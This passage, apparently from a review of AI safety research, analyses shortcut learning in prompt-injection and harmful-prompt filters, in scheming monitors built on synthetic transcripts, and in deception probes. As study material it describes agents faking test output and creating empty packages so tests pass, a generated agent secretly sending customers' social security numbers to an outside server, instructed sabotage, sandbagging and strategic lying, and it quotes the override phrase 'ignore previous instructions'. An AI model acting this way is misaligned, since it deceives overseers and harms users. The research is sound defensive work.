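They then drew up to 100 words at random from the 100 words most typical of harmful prompts and strung them together into meaningless prompts. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally rejected more of these as the number of words grew, compared with prompts made of random words. When the researchers instead added words typical of safe prompts to 683 harmful ones, NemoGuard missed 135 and WildGuard missed 20. The filters' recall on the same benchmark implies that they missed about 40 and 5 without the added words.

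No one would send a string of menacing words as a request, and a cautious filter might reasonably reject one, so the researchers also tested six filters on six existing benchmarks. WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on XSTest, where the safe prompts have a vocabulary like that of the safe prompts in its training data, but only 39.9% on ORBench, where the vocabulary differs. However, five of the six filters, including some trained on different data, had their lowest precision on ORBench, so the vocabulary of WildGuard's training prompts can't be the whole explanation.

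XSTest also shows that WildGuard does more than count words. WildGuard caught 91.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts, even though they contain a larger share of safe-sounding words than its safe prompts do (36.2% against 29.4%). The keywords probably affect WildGuard's score but don't determine it.

To reduce the influence of keywords, Tasawong and colleagues also had WildGuard score a copy of each prompt with the words in random order. Shuffling keeps the vocabulary but destroys most of the meaning. They subtracted a share of this second score from the original, weighted by the number of harmful-sounding words in the prompt. With this correction at full strength, average precision over the six benchmarks rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, while recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. The same correction for safe-sounding words raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 65.1%.

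### Trigger words and the PIGuard repair

For prompt injection filters, suspicious cues include words such as "ignore" and "cancel". *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless inputs that contain such words, and a new filter, also called PIGuard, trained to be less sensitive to them. An earlier version of the paper, *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), uses the filter's former name.

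To find the trigger words, the researchers compared word frequencies in a collection of attacks and a collection of harmless prompts, and picked words that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise removed the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words, and the researchers checked them by hand.

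The table converts Li and Liu's accuracies into false positive rates and recall. The ordinary prompts and the attacks come from other benchmarks.

| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
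| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

ProtectAI v2 has the clearest hidden weakness, because its false positive rate on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to its rate on NotInject. The first three filters flag most harmless prompts of any kind, which an ordinary test would have exposed. LlamaGuard 3 flagged only one NotInject sentence but also missed most of the attacks. NotInject contains no attacks, so a filter that never flags anything would get a perfect score on it. A 50% baseline is not meaningful for a set with only one class, although Li and Liu describe accuracy near 60% as close to random guessing.

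Li and Liu's repair starts from a filter trained in the usual way. They gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the filter flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these sentences to the training data, and retrained the filter from scratch.

| Harmless sentences generated | NotInject flagged | Attacks caught |
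|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

With up to 1,000 sentences, the repair reduced false alarms without lowering recall below its starting point, but by 2,000 recall had dropped below that point. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average accuracy. They apparently measured that accuracy on the same test sets they used for their main results, so those results probably overstate PIGuard's performance a little.

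New training data can make a filter flag more harmless inputs. Earlier in training, they had added 435 synthetic attacks in formats such as email, CSV and JSON, with no harmless counterparts from the same process. Recall rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the filter flagged 35.7% of NotInject, up from 24.8%.

GPT-4o-mini wrote both the repair sentences and NotInject, using the same prompt, which raises a more serious doubt about the repair. PIGuard may have partly learned to recognise how that model writes harmless sentences, which would be another shortcut. On a separate set of difficult harmless examples, the repair reduced false alarms only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

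PIGuard also does poorly on the text that agents read. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran detectors on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them, enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one was a password confirmation.

### How many of the alarms come from the words

NotInject differs from ordinary prompts in more than its trigger words. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, partly isolated the effect of the trigger words by testing five filters on the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three of them, and then on the same sentences with those words removed. The table shows the share of sentences that each filter flagged.

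| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts | Three trigger words | Same sentences, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the words eliminated more than half of ProtectAI v2's false alarms, so that filter relies on them. For LakeraGuard, the words explain only about 11 points of the 49-point gap between ordinary prompts and NotInject, and the rest must come from something else in the sentences, perhaps their topics or the way GPT-4o-mini writes. Removing them hardly changed Deepset's results. Li and colleagues describe the results as causal evidence that surface patterns drive the decisions, but that conclusion fits ProtectAI v2 and PromptGuard 2 much better than the other three filters.

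They also claim in their abstract that inserting a single trigger token raises false refusals by up to 50%. But the largest increase they report, 49.4 points for LakeraGuard, comes from comparing ordinary prompts with different sentences that contain three trigger words. That result is also uncertain, because Li and Liu had measured a false positive rate of about 20% for LakeraGuard on the same 113 sentences. LakeraGuard is a commercial product and may have changed between the two tests. Li and colleagues do not report recall for any of the five filters, so their results do not show how many attacks PromptGuard 2 misses in exchange for its low false positive rate.

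### Position and topic

Li and colleagues also tested Llama 3 and Mistral models fine-tuned with StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a model to resist injected instructions. Though not monitors, these models too learn from constructed attacks, which often come late in the prompt.

The researchers put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and counted how often the model gave no usable answer to each. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral with SecAlign gave no usable answer to 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second. The rates were 2.4% and 62.2% for Mistral with StruQ, and 2.7% and 2.3% for unmodified Mistral. For Llama 3 with StruQ, they were 6.0% and 90.0%.

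The Mistral results are better evidence of a position shortcut than the Llama result. The Llama prompt put the second question in a separate input field, and StruQ trains a model to prioritise instructions over data fields, so ignoring a question there is close to the intended behaviour. The Mistral prompt put both questions in the instruction. The refusal counts may also include answers that were merely cut short, because every unusable answer was counted as a refusal.

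The evidence for topic as a cue is weaker. Average accuracy on three exam benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. Li and colleagues attribute this to topics missing from the training data, but they did not test familiar topics for comparison, so the fine-tuning may have made the models worse at answering questions in general.

Their experiments do not measure whether the same shortcuts also lower recall. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that defences trained in this way missed 73% to 86% of the attacks that lacked the usual surface features and refused 25% to 71% of harmless inputs.

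### Long transcripts

Length can also make a harmless record look suspicious. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, used seven Claude models to monitor transcripts of an agent that reads a user's emails and pays her friends what she owes them. They added irrelevant email and file searches to produce transcripts ranging from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. Each bad transcript contained a violation, such as a payment to the wrong person, and had a benign partner without it. The monitors scored suspicion from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated a suspicion gap:

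Δ = mean score of bad transcripts − mean score of benign transcripts

Above 30,000 tokens, the standard monitors gave benign transcripts higher scores than bad ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overload, where monitors that fail to track events rate transcripts as suspicious by default.

The bad and benign partners were about equally long, so a tendency to score long inputs higher would, by itself, have raised both scores and left the gap between them unchanged, except where scores reached the maximum of 5. The monitors must therefore also have become worse at detecting the violation. The paper uses Δ instead of recall at a fixed false positive rate, so it does not show how many violations a working monitor would miss.

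The added searches also changed what the agent appeared to be doing. For three of the four types of violation, added material made up about half of the longest transcripts, and the sequence of actions no longer resembled the original. An agent that searches through dozens of irrelevant emails before making a payment might look odd however long the transcript is. For the fourth type, in which the agent splits one large payment into several, the sequence of actions stayed close to the original, and Sonnet 4.5's gap still collapsed. This suggests that length itself was the cause, but the results for this type are harder to interpret because Claude Haiku 4.5 refused on safety grounds to assess at least 80% of these transcripts at every length.

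A two-step monitor, in which one model extracted the relevant facts and a second judged only those facts, did better than the standard monitor. It kept the gap above 1.5 for most types of violation, even in the longest transcripts. However, the first model's instructions were specific to the type of violation, while the standard monitor had to look for anything suspicious.

### Suspicious words as evidence

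A suspicious word is arguably legitimate evidence of an attack. Attackers do write "ignore previous instructions" more often than other people, so a filter that disregarded the phrase would lose useful information. Both the correction by Tasawong and colleagues and the largest dose of PIGuard's repair lowered recall, so the words had been helping the filters catch real attacks.

But a word can be good evidence of an attack without being enough reason to block an input. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack and that a certain word is 50 times as common in attacks as in harmless inputs. An input containing the word then has about a 0.5% chance of being an attack. Blocking on the word alone would make sense only if a missed attack were about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The rest of the input usually shows whether it is an attack. In one of Li and Liu's examples, a user asks whether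 to ignore a warning in some code, and the filter can use the whole sentence to classify the request.

The defender could also accept the false alarms for the sake of safety. That may be reasonable for a monitor that sends a few sessions to human reviewers, but it is harder to justify for a filter that checks every tool output, because errors accumulate over a task. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. If the errors were independent, a task with three outputs would have a 66% chance of at least one false alarm, and the measured share of stopped tasks was 69.1%. False alarms also waste reviewers' time. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) finds that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream transcript monitors concern safe transcripts. That share would be higher wherever misbehaviour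 is rarer than in the test data.

### How unusual the harmless inputs are

Testing on constructed harmless inputs measures f₁ but not q, and the false positive rate in deployment depends on both. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) has 1,472 harmless prompts, of which 600 were written to resemble attacks and 872 were selected by topic from public collections. It reports the two groups separately and describes the combined false positive rate as a stress-test result, not an estimate for deployment traffic.

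The inputs can also be as artificial as the attack data they are meant to expose. In NotInject, everyday queries fall from 58 of the sentences with one trigger word to 19 of the 113 with three, while technical queries rise from 16 to 41. A filter that tends to flag technical language would therefore appear to become more sensitive as the number of trigger words grows. Sentences that must include three words from a list may also read oddly, and a filter that flags odd text would do badly on them even if it didn't rely on any of those words.

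The harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo avoid part of this problem because nobody wrote them to look like attacks, but they still come from a benchmark. In the same study, ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so even a test on ordinary documents would have been misleading about how it behaves in an agent.

A good result on such a set applies only to the cues it contains. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), WildGuard flagged at most 2.65% of the inputs in any NotInject subset, although Tasawong and colleagues had found that it relies on keywords. NotInject uses words typical of injection attacks rather than the harmful-request keywords that WildGuard relies on.

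Including harmful inputs with the same vocabulary would also measure recall. *The Illusion of Intent* tests probes this way, on pairs of benign and malicious prompts that share words but differ in intent. In a separate test, removing telltale words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had only lost its cue would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probes ranked most benign prompts above malicious ones, so the edit must have done more than remove information.

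## Monitors built on generated transcripts and tested on sandboxed runs

A monitor that relies on a cue found only in its development data should do worse on data made in another way. A transfer test checks for this, and Storf and colleagues ran one on monitors for scheming. They chose and refined the monitors' prompts on synthetic transcripts from STRIDE and Gloom, the two pipelines described earlier, then tested the monitors on sandboxed runs.

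### How STRIDE and Gloom produce a transcript

STRIDE writes a whole transcript at once and revises it until it looks realistic. The researchers drew up 77 settings, 376 user tasks and 73 hidden objectives for it, grouped so that each combination makes sense. The settings range from an AI research lab to the operating system of a brain implant. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the transcripts and Claude Sonnet 4 judges their realism. Claude's prompt is worded as a question from a researcher who can't remember which transcripts are real, and it asks for evidence on both sides. Gemini gets at most 15 attempts. Once a transcript containing misbehaviour passes, Gemini lists the messages where it occurs.

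In Gloom, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays every part:

1. It expands a short definition of scheming into a detailed description.
2. It invents scenarios, each with a user's request and a set of tools.
3. For each scenario it writes several behaviours, some scheming and some benign.
4. One copy of the model plays the agent and a second plays the computer, until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit, typically 15 to 20 turns.
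5. A judge rates the transcript on 26 aspects, and the researchers discard it mainly if the agent did not do what it was told.

In one Gloom transcript, an agent has to speed up a financial company's database, and it does. It also installs a procedure that sends customers' social security numbers and account balances to an outside server every 15 minutes, and explains this as data collection for query optimisation.

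### Why the filters see the hidden plan

Both pipelines sometimes fail, for example by producing a "bad" transcript in which the agent never misbehaves, so the researchers need a filter. A filter that had to find the scheming unaided would miss the same cases as the monitor. Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain scheming and the monitor would recognise it in 700. The filter would keep those 700 and discard the other 300. The monitor would then have 100% recall on the remaining transcripts, and anyone refining its prompt would never see the cases it misses.

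Storf and colleagues therefore give their filters the hidden plan. STRIDE's filter checks that the messages on Gemini's list exist and contain the behaviour described. Gloom's judge compares the run with the agent's instructions and is told not to reject misbehaviour for being well hidden. Confirming a known plan is much easier than discovering an unknown one, so these filters should keep many cases that a monitor would miss.

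A filter that is given the plan may also mislabel harmless actions as scheming. In one STRIDE transcript, an agent tests two models on a safety benchmark, finds 58 duplicates among its 1,250 entries, and keeps the versions with easier difficulty ratings. The transcript is labeled as scheming because the agent's hidden objective was to manipulate safety research. But the agent tells the user which versions it kept. A monitor that isn't given the plan can match the label only by treating this questionable but openly reported choice as deception. Refining a prompt on many such cases could make a monitor flag ordinary data cleaning.

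### The monitors and the test

The development data consisted of 1,000 transcripts from each pipeline, half of them bad. In a preliminary study with larger pools, the ranking of candidate prompts stabilized at about that size.

The test set had 7,500 sandboxed runs, also half bad. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced a third of them. Five environments supplied 1,500 runs each:

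- BashBench, where the agent works on a Linux command line;
- Infrastructure-as-Code, where it edits cloud configurations;
- RogueEval, where it can edit the code that runs or evaluates it;
- AgentDojo and SHADE-Arena, where it handles email, calendars, payments and similar office work.

The baseline prompt asks only for a suspicion score between 1 and 10. Storf and colleagues tried to improve on it with three methods, using only synthetic transcripts. The simplest was a prompt sweep, in which they scored 15 prompts (12 written by language models and three by hand) and kept the best.

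The second method was refinement by hand. The researchers grouped a monitor's errors by theme and looked for other monitors that had judged the same transcripts correctly. They took the missing reasoning from those monitors and wrote five versions of it, from a gentle hint to a strict rule. They kept the version that did best on a validation set and repeated the process up to three times.

The third method was automated and used two programs. In one of them, GEPA, a language model diagnoses the monitor's failures and rewrites its prompt.

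They scored the monitors with the partial AUROC (pAUROC) introduced earlier, which equals the average recall over false positive rates from 0 to 20%.

### Results on sandboxed runs

The table gives the scores of four prompts on the sandboxed runs. The researchers recommend using the last three with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor.

| Prompt | pAUROC |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.735 |
| Best of 15 on Gloom | 0.863 |
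| Best of 15 on STRIDE | 0.889 |
| Baseline refined by hand on Gloom | 0.895 |

When the search also covered the monitor model, the winners scored 0.853 for Gloom and 0.866 for STRIDE. All of these scores are well above the baseline, so using synthetic transcripts to choose a prompt did help on real software.

A pilot with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, shows where the improvement came from. Storf and colleagues tested Kimi without optimisation, with prompts from each of the three methods, and after fine-tuning on the synthetic transcripts.

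| Environment | Untuned | Best of sweep | Refined by hand | GEPA | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BashBench | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| Infrastructure-as-Code | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.949 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| AgentDojo | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| SHADE-Arena | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.739 | 0.833 | 0.826 |
| RogueEval | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.655 | 0.737 |
| Unweighted average | 0.708 | 0.891 | 0.889 | 0.883 | 0.897 |

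Kimi already did well on BashBench and Infrastructure-as-Code, where the side tasks include running a malicious script and adding an administrator backdoor, so nearly all the improvement came from the other three environments. A good score on BashBench is therefore weak evidence that anything transferred from the synthetic data.

On held-out synthetic transcripts, Kimi scored 0.866 before fine-tuning and 0.897 at its best point. The fine-tuned model scored 0.907 on the sandboxed runs. Moving to real software apparently did not lower its score, but the sandboxed runs may have been easier. The researchers designed the side tasks to be clearly egregious, and they dropped inputs longer than 24,000 tokens, which removed 45% of the SHADE-Arena runs. They suspect the removed runs were harder than average.

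### Where further optimisation stops helping

Refining the baseline prompt by hand raised its score on both the synthetic transcripts and the sandboxed runs. When Storf and colleagues instead refined the best prompt from the Gloom sweep, its score rose only on the synthetic transcripts. They call this overfitting and advise developers to stop after a sweep.

Their results support a weaker conclusion, that more work seldom improves a prompt that is already good. They report that further optimising the best sweep prompts generally did not significantly improve the synthetic scores. If neither the synthetic score nor the test score improves, the monitor has reached a ceiling, which is different from overfitting. However, refining prompts by hand on STRIDE did produce a significant gain over the sweep, and the prompt with the highest test score had been through several rounds of refinement.

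Storf and colleagues offer two explanations for the ceiling. The first is that the synthetic data are too narrow or contain too many artefacts, so further optimisation fits quirks of the data. An example GEPA prompt fits this explanation, as it contains detailed rules for content moderation, resource allocation and hiring, which none of the five sandboxed environments are about. It also instructs the monitor to give low suspicion scores to agents that build oversight mechanisms and suggest checks on their own work. Benign agents in generated stories may often do this, but an honest agent fixing a shell script has little reason to. However, the researchers did not isolate an artefact and show that it changed a monitor's decisions. The hand-refined prompt with the highest test score also mentions misleading auditors and biased data collection, so instructions that reflect the synthetic scenarios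 aren't necessarily harmful.

The other explanation is that an instruction in the prompt, such as one to be more suspicious of deleted files, affects the monitor's judgment of every transcript, so correcting one error tends to cause others. The Kimi results show a similar tradeoff, with GEPA's prompt doing better than the sweep's by 0.049 on SHADE-Arena but worse by 0.094 on RogueEval.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can in principle correct one kind of case without disturbing the rest. If the main obstacle were that prompts are too blunt to do this, fine-tuning should have done better than the sweep, but it did about equally well. The data is therefore a more likely cause of the ceiling, although Storf and colleagues tried only simple forms of fine-tuning and regard the result as a lower bound. In the training examples, every benign transcript was scored 1 and every bad one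 10, and with aggressive settings Kimi learned to give almost no other scores. At the highest learning rate, 87% of its scores on held-out synthetic transcripts were 1 or 10 after 80 training steps, and its partial AUROC fell because it could no longer rank cases by degree of suspicion. So a decline after heavy training can have a cause unrelated to shortcuts.

### What successful transfer proves

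The result rules out one kind of shortcut, in which the best monitors depend on oddities in invented tool results, because those oddities disappear when agents use real software. The test is also stricter than holding out one environment when all the data come from a single collection process. In LinuxArena, holding out an environment left the traces of collection intact.

However, most of these monitors learned very little from the synthetic data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already recognise sabotage, and the data was used to choose or adjust its prompt. A monitor trained mainly on synthetic examples has far more opportunity to pick up shortcuts, and the Kimi pilot is the study's only test of one. Even the ranking of prompts did not always carry over to the sandboxed runs. With STRIDE, the worst, median and best prompts kept their order. With Gloom, the best prompt did slightly worse than the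 median one, though the error bars overlap.

Testing transfer can't expose a shortcut that both kinds of data share, and the generated transcripts and sandboxed runs have a good deal in common. The researchers requested the misbehaviour in both, so both may contain the traces of such requests described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the STRIDE transcripts and produced a third of the sandboxed runs. The researchers also checked that every side task in the test matched the definition of scheming used for the synthetic data. This makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the test data more like the development data than deployment data would be.

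The test set may also lack difficult cases, because the researchers dropped the roughly 49% of side-task runs without confirmed sabotage. If the 3,750 bad runs in the test set are all the confirmed successes, the researchers dropped about 3,600 others, an unknown mix of failed attempts, refusals and runs in which the agent ignored the side task. Suppose 1,000 of these were genuine attempts and a monitor catches 80% of the successful sabotage. If it caught 40% of the failed attempts, its recall over all attempts would be 72%. If it caught all of them, because failures are often clumsy, its recall would be 84%. Dropping these runs could therefore make the measured recall either too high or too low.

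Side tasks that require many careful steps probably fail more often, so the test set likely contains fewer of them. The test set also leaves out sabotage that no program can verify, such as slanted advice or a biased analysis. The synthetic data include such cases, but the sandboxed runs can't show whether the monitors detect them on real software.

### The 2025 pilot

*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, an earlier pilot from the same project, used sandboxed runs for both development and testing. The researchers developed monitor prompts on runs of instructed sabotage in four environments, then tested the best monitor on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. They produced the bad test runs with prompts that induced the agents to cheat, for example with a statement that code review was switched off. The monitor's AUROC was 99.3% on the development data and 93.9% on SWE-bench.

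These figures can't be compared directly with the later ones, because the full AUROC is a more lenient measure and the pilot's monitors could also read the agents' reasoning where it was available. The fall of 5.4 points has at least two possible causes. The best of 12 combinations of prompt and model was chosen on the development data, so it will usually score a little better there than elsewhere. The misbehaviour also changed, from sabotage to cheating on tests, which may have been harder to detect.

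The pilot's labels probably make the monitor look better than it is. Several prompted language models screened the SWE-bench runs, and they probably made mistakes similar to the monitor's, as the researchers acknowledge. The same concern later led the team to give its filters the hidden plan. A run with a cheating prompt counted as bad if any of the screening models gave it a high score, and a run without one counted as honest if all of them gave it low scores. People reviewed the rest, but in practice the researchers omitted any run whose label they would have changed. In a worked example, they estimate that the shared mistakes would raise the monitor's measured accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the estimate covers only mislabelled runs, not the omitted ones.

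The pilot also found misbehaviour in runs where agents had not been told to misbehave. On SWE-bench, agents made up successful test output after the real tests had failed, and on the command line they created empty software packages so that tests would pass. The later study counts every run without a side task as benign, so if a monitor had correctly flagged this behaviour, the flag would have counted as a false positive.

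### Keeping synthetic violations out of the final test

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used synthetic cases only for development. Their monitors, which they call scanners, look for flaws in a benchmark, such as a missing tool or a correct answer that the agent can find in a file. Ordinary benchmark runs contained few clear examples, so the researchers created more. They created cases of answer access by putting the correct solution in a hidden message to the agent, then deleting that message before running the scanner on the transcript. They created tool failures by making a tool return errors or by removing it.

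The synthetic cases of answer access were poor imitations. Agents that had received the solution often ignored it and attempted the task honestly, sometimes failing, so their transcripts showed little or no sign of the leak. When the researchers told agents to reveal their access, for example by announcing that they knew the answer, the scanners almost always flagged the run, but this behaviour was much less realistic. A test on these synthetic cases could have produced nearly any recall, depending on the share of agents told to reveal their access.

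Mohl and colleagues used only ordinary benchmark runs for the final test, with human judgments as the labels. The GPT-5.4 scanner found 70% of the cases of answer access, with a false positive rate of 16%. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner found 42%, with a false positive rate of 5%. On ordinary runs from the development set, the scanners had found 53% and 47% respectively. These figures show no clear sign of overfitting. However, the comparison favours the test set, because reviewers could see the scanners' output when grading that set but not when grading the development set.

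Some errors did come from unfamiliar material. The development set contained no conversations with a simulated customer, and the GPT-5.4 scanner later treated a customer's mention of an order number as a leaked answer. The Claude scanner, which had the same prompt, did not make this mistake.

Leaving out synthetic violations made the estimates less precise. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed cases of each flaw, but found 62 of answer access and only 10 of tool failure. The GPT-5.4 scanner's recall for tool failures was 74%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%. With 3,750 bad runs, Storf and colleagues could measure small differences between prompts, but only on sabotage they had ordered.

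## Staged and spontaneous misbehaviour compared

A deployed monitor has to catch misbehaviour that nobody told the model to produce. Testing whether staged examples prepare a monitor for this requires staged and spontaneous examples of the same behaviour, and few datasets contain both. Most of the evidence comes from probes that detect lies, because a model can lie in a single reply, whether or not it is told to. For agents, the main source is METR's MALT, which has a small number of spontaneous cases.

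### The source of a response and its subject

Kirch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, trained probes for eight behaviours on responses of four kinds:

- In a natural response, the model shows the behaviour without any push towards it.
- In an incentivised response, the prompt gives the model a reason to show the behaviour but does not ask for it.
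- In an instructed response, the prompt asks for the behaviour.
- An off-policy response comes from another model or a person, and the monitored model only reads it. The other three kinds are on-policy, because the monitored model wrote them itself.

How much the source mattered depended on the behaviour. Probes for behaviours visible in the text, such as using lists, generalised comparatively well. The largest failures were for behaviours defined by intent, such as strategic deception.

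This is plausibly because a list looks much the same whoever wrote it and for whatever reason, while "the shipment arrived safely" may be a lie, a mistake or a line in a story. A probe trained on another model's lists can therefore use the same evidence everywhere, but a probe for lying has to detect something about the model's state. That state may be different when the model is told to lie, or absent when it reads someone else's lie. A probe trained on instructed data can also learn to detect the instruction instead, which is easier.

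Natural examples of deception and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) are scarce, so Kirch and colleagues looked for a substitute test. They found that when probes trained on off-policy data worked on incentivised responses, those probes also tended to work on natural ones. On that basis they predict that probes for deception and sandbagging may fail in real monitoring, though they are extrapolating from other behaviours and did not observe such a failure.

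Changing the domain (the subject and setting of the conversations) lowered scores even more than changing the source of the responses, and scores fell most for deception probes. Kirch and colleagues conclude that developers who lack on-policy data from the right domain should use off-policy data from that domain rather than on-policy data from another.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, also varied the two factors separately, but found that the source could matter about as much as the dataset. They used DolusChat, in which each example has a system prompt with some sensitive facts, a user's question, and a truthful and a deceptive answer. Probes trained and tested on the original answers, which people or frontier models had written, flagged under 3% of truthful answers at 90% recall, except on the smallest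 model. The team then tested these probes on the monitored model's own answers to the same prompts. At high recall, the probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged more than half of the truthful answers. A probe trained on another dataset, MASK, and tested on DolusChat's original answers flagged about half of the truthful ones at 99% recall.

The original answers are also terse, while the models' own answers are longer and follow the instructions less reliably. The damage may therefore come from style and length rather than from who wrote the answer.

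### An optimistic result and a failed extension

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) had reported much better transfer in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with pairs of honest and dishonest responses to instructions, then tested them in scenarios such as insider trading, where the model lies without being told to. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

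Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROCs, which use no single threshold.

It is also debatable how spontaneous the test cases are. In the insider trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use, and later has to answer its boss's questions about the trade. Smith and colleagues' doubt about role-played lies applies here too. A probe trained on instructed lies might do well on this scenario because the model is playing a role in both datasets.

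In 2026, an independent researcher published less encouraging results on a forum, using three of the same datasets: roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging. For each of five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset. Across the 30 tests on the other datasets, the average was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

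This doesn't contradict the 70B result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on a separate set of instructed pairs, not on the three test sets, and their model had produced the responses. In the forum study, small models read responses that the 70B model had written. A model reading a lie that another model wrote may not enter the state that a probe for lying is supposed to detect, which would make a probe trained this way more likely to rely on the text.

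The details suggest that it did. Probes trained on roleplaying had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually rated honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. This can happen if a cue accompanies deception in one dataset and honesty in the other. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled examples from the new setting to know to do this. Within the sandbagging dataset, even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99, which also suggests an easy cue. That dataset has multiple-choice answers, whereas the roleplaying dataset has free conversation.

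### Do the datasets measure the same behaviour?

A probe that doesn't rely on a shortcut can still fail on a new dataset if the two datasets use the same name for different behaviours. Playing a dishonest character, concealing a trade and choosing a wrong answer count as deception in these studies, but a model may represent them differently. Smith and colleagues give an example from an early version of a dataset in which a user asks a biology question, says that the right answer will help build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A wrong answer counted as deception, but Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately, which is closer to a refusal than to a lie.

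Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found similar failures when the monitored models, four sizes of Gemma 3, wrote the responses themselves. The table shows the AUROCs for the largest model.

| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on roleplay | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Roleplay | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
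| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

System prompts induced the deception in all three datasets, so the table compares staged lies with other staged lies. Poor transfer between two of these datasets therefore does not by itself show that staged and spontaneous deception differ.

Kumar attributes the failures to different kinds of deception occupying different regions of the model's activations. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the target dataset didn't help, which rules out a simple mismatch of layers. However, transfer from factual questions to MASK rose from 0.215 to 0.753 and then fell to 0.147 as the models grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. Quirks of the datasets could explain these swings as easily as a stable difference between kinds of deception could.

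Another of Kumar's tests gives more direct evidence of a shortcut. The factual dataset uses one system prompt to request honest answers and another to request false ones. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the models gave the correct answer anyway. A probe that detects false statements should give these examples lower scores than the real lies. The AUROC was 1.000 on the real lies and 0.998 on the correct answers for the 27B model, and 0.998 and 0.999 for the 4B model. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, whether or not a lie follows. The probe could also be detecting an intention to lie that the model failed to carry out, but Kumar's explanation is simpler and fits equally well. A probe that relied on the prompt would have nothing to detect when a model lies unprompted.

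### One probe tested on both kinds of lie

An appendix to the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues has the closest comparison. When they collected the monitored models' own answers to DolusChat prompts, they usually added an instruction to deceive, but some models lied without one. These spontaneous lies made up 271 of the 2,979 deceptive answers in the test data for the 8B model and 122 of 2,928 for the 70B model.

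The researchers calculated a paired AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a deceptive answer above the truthful answer to the same prompt. Pairing the answers prevents differences between prompts from affecting the result.

| Lies tested | Probe trained on | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | The model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
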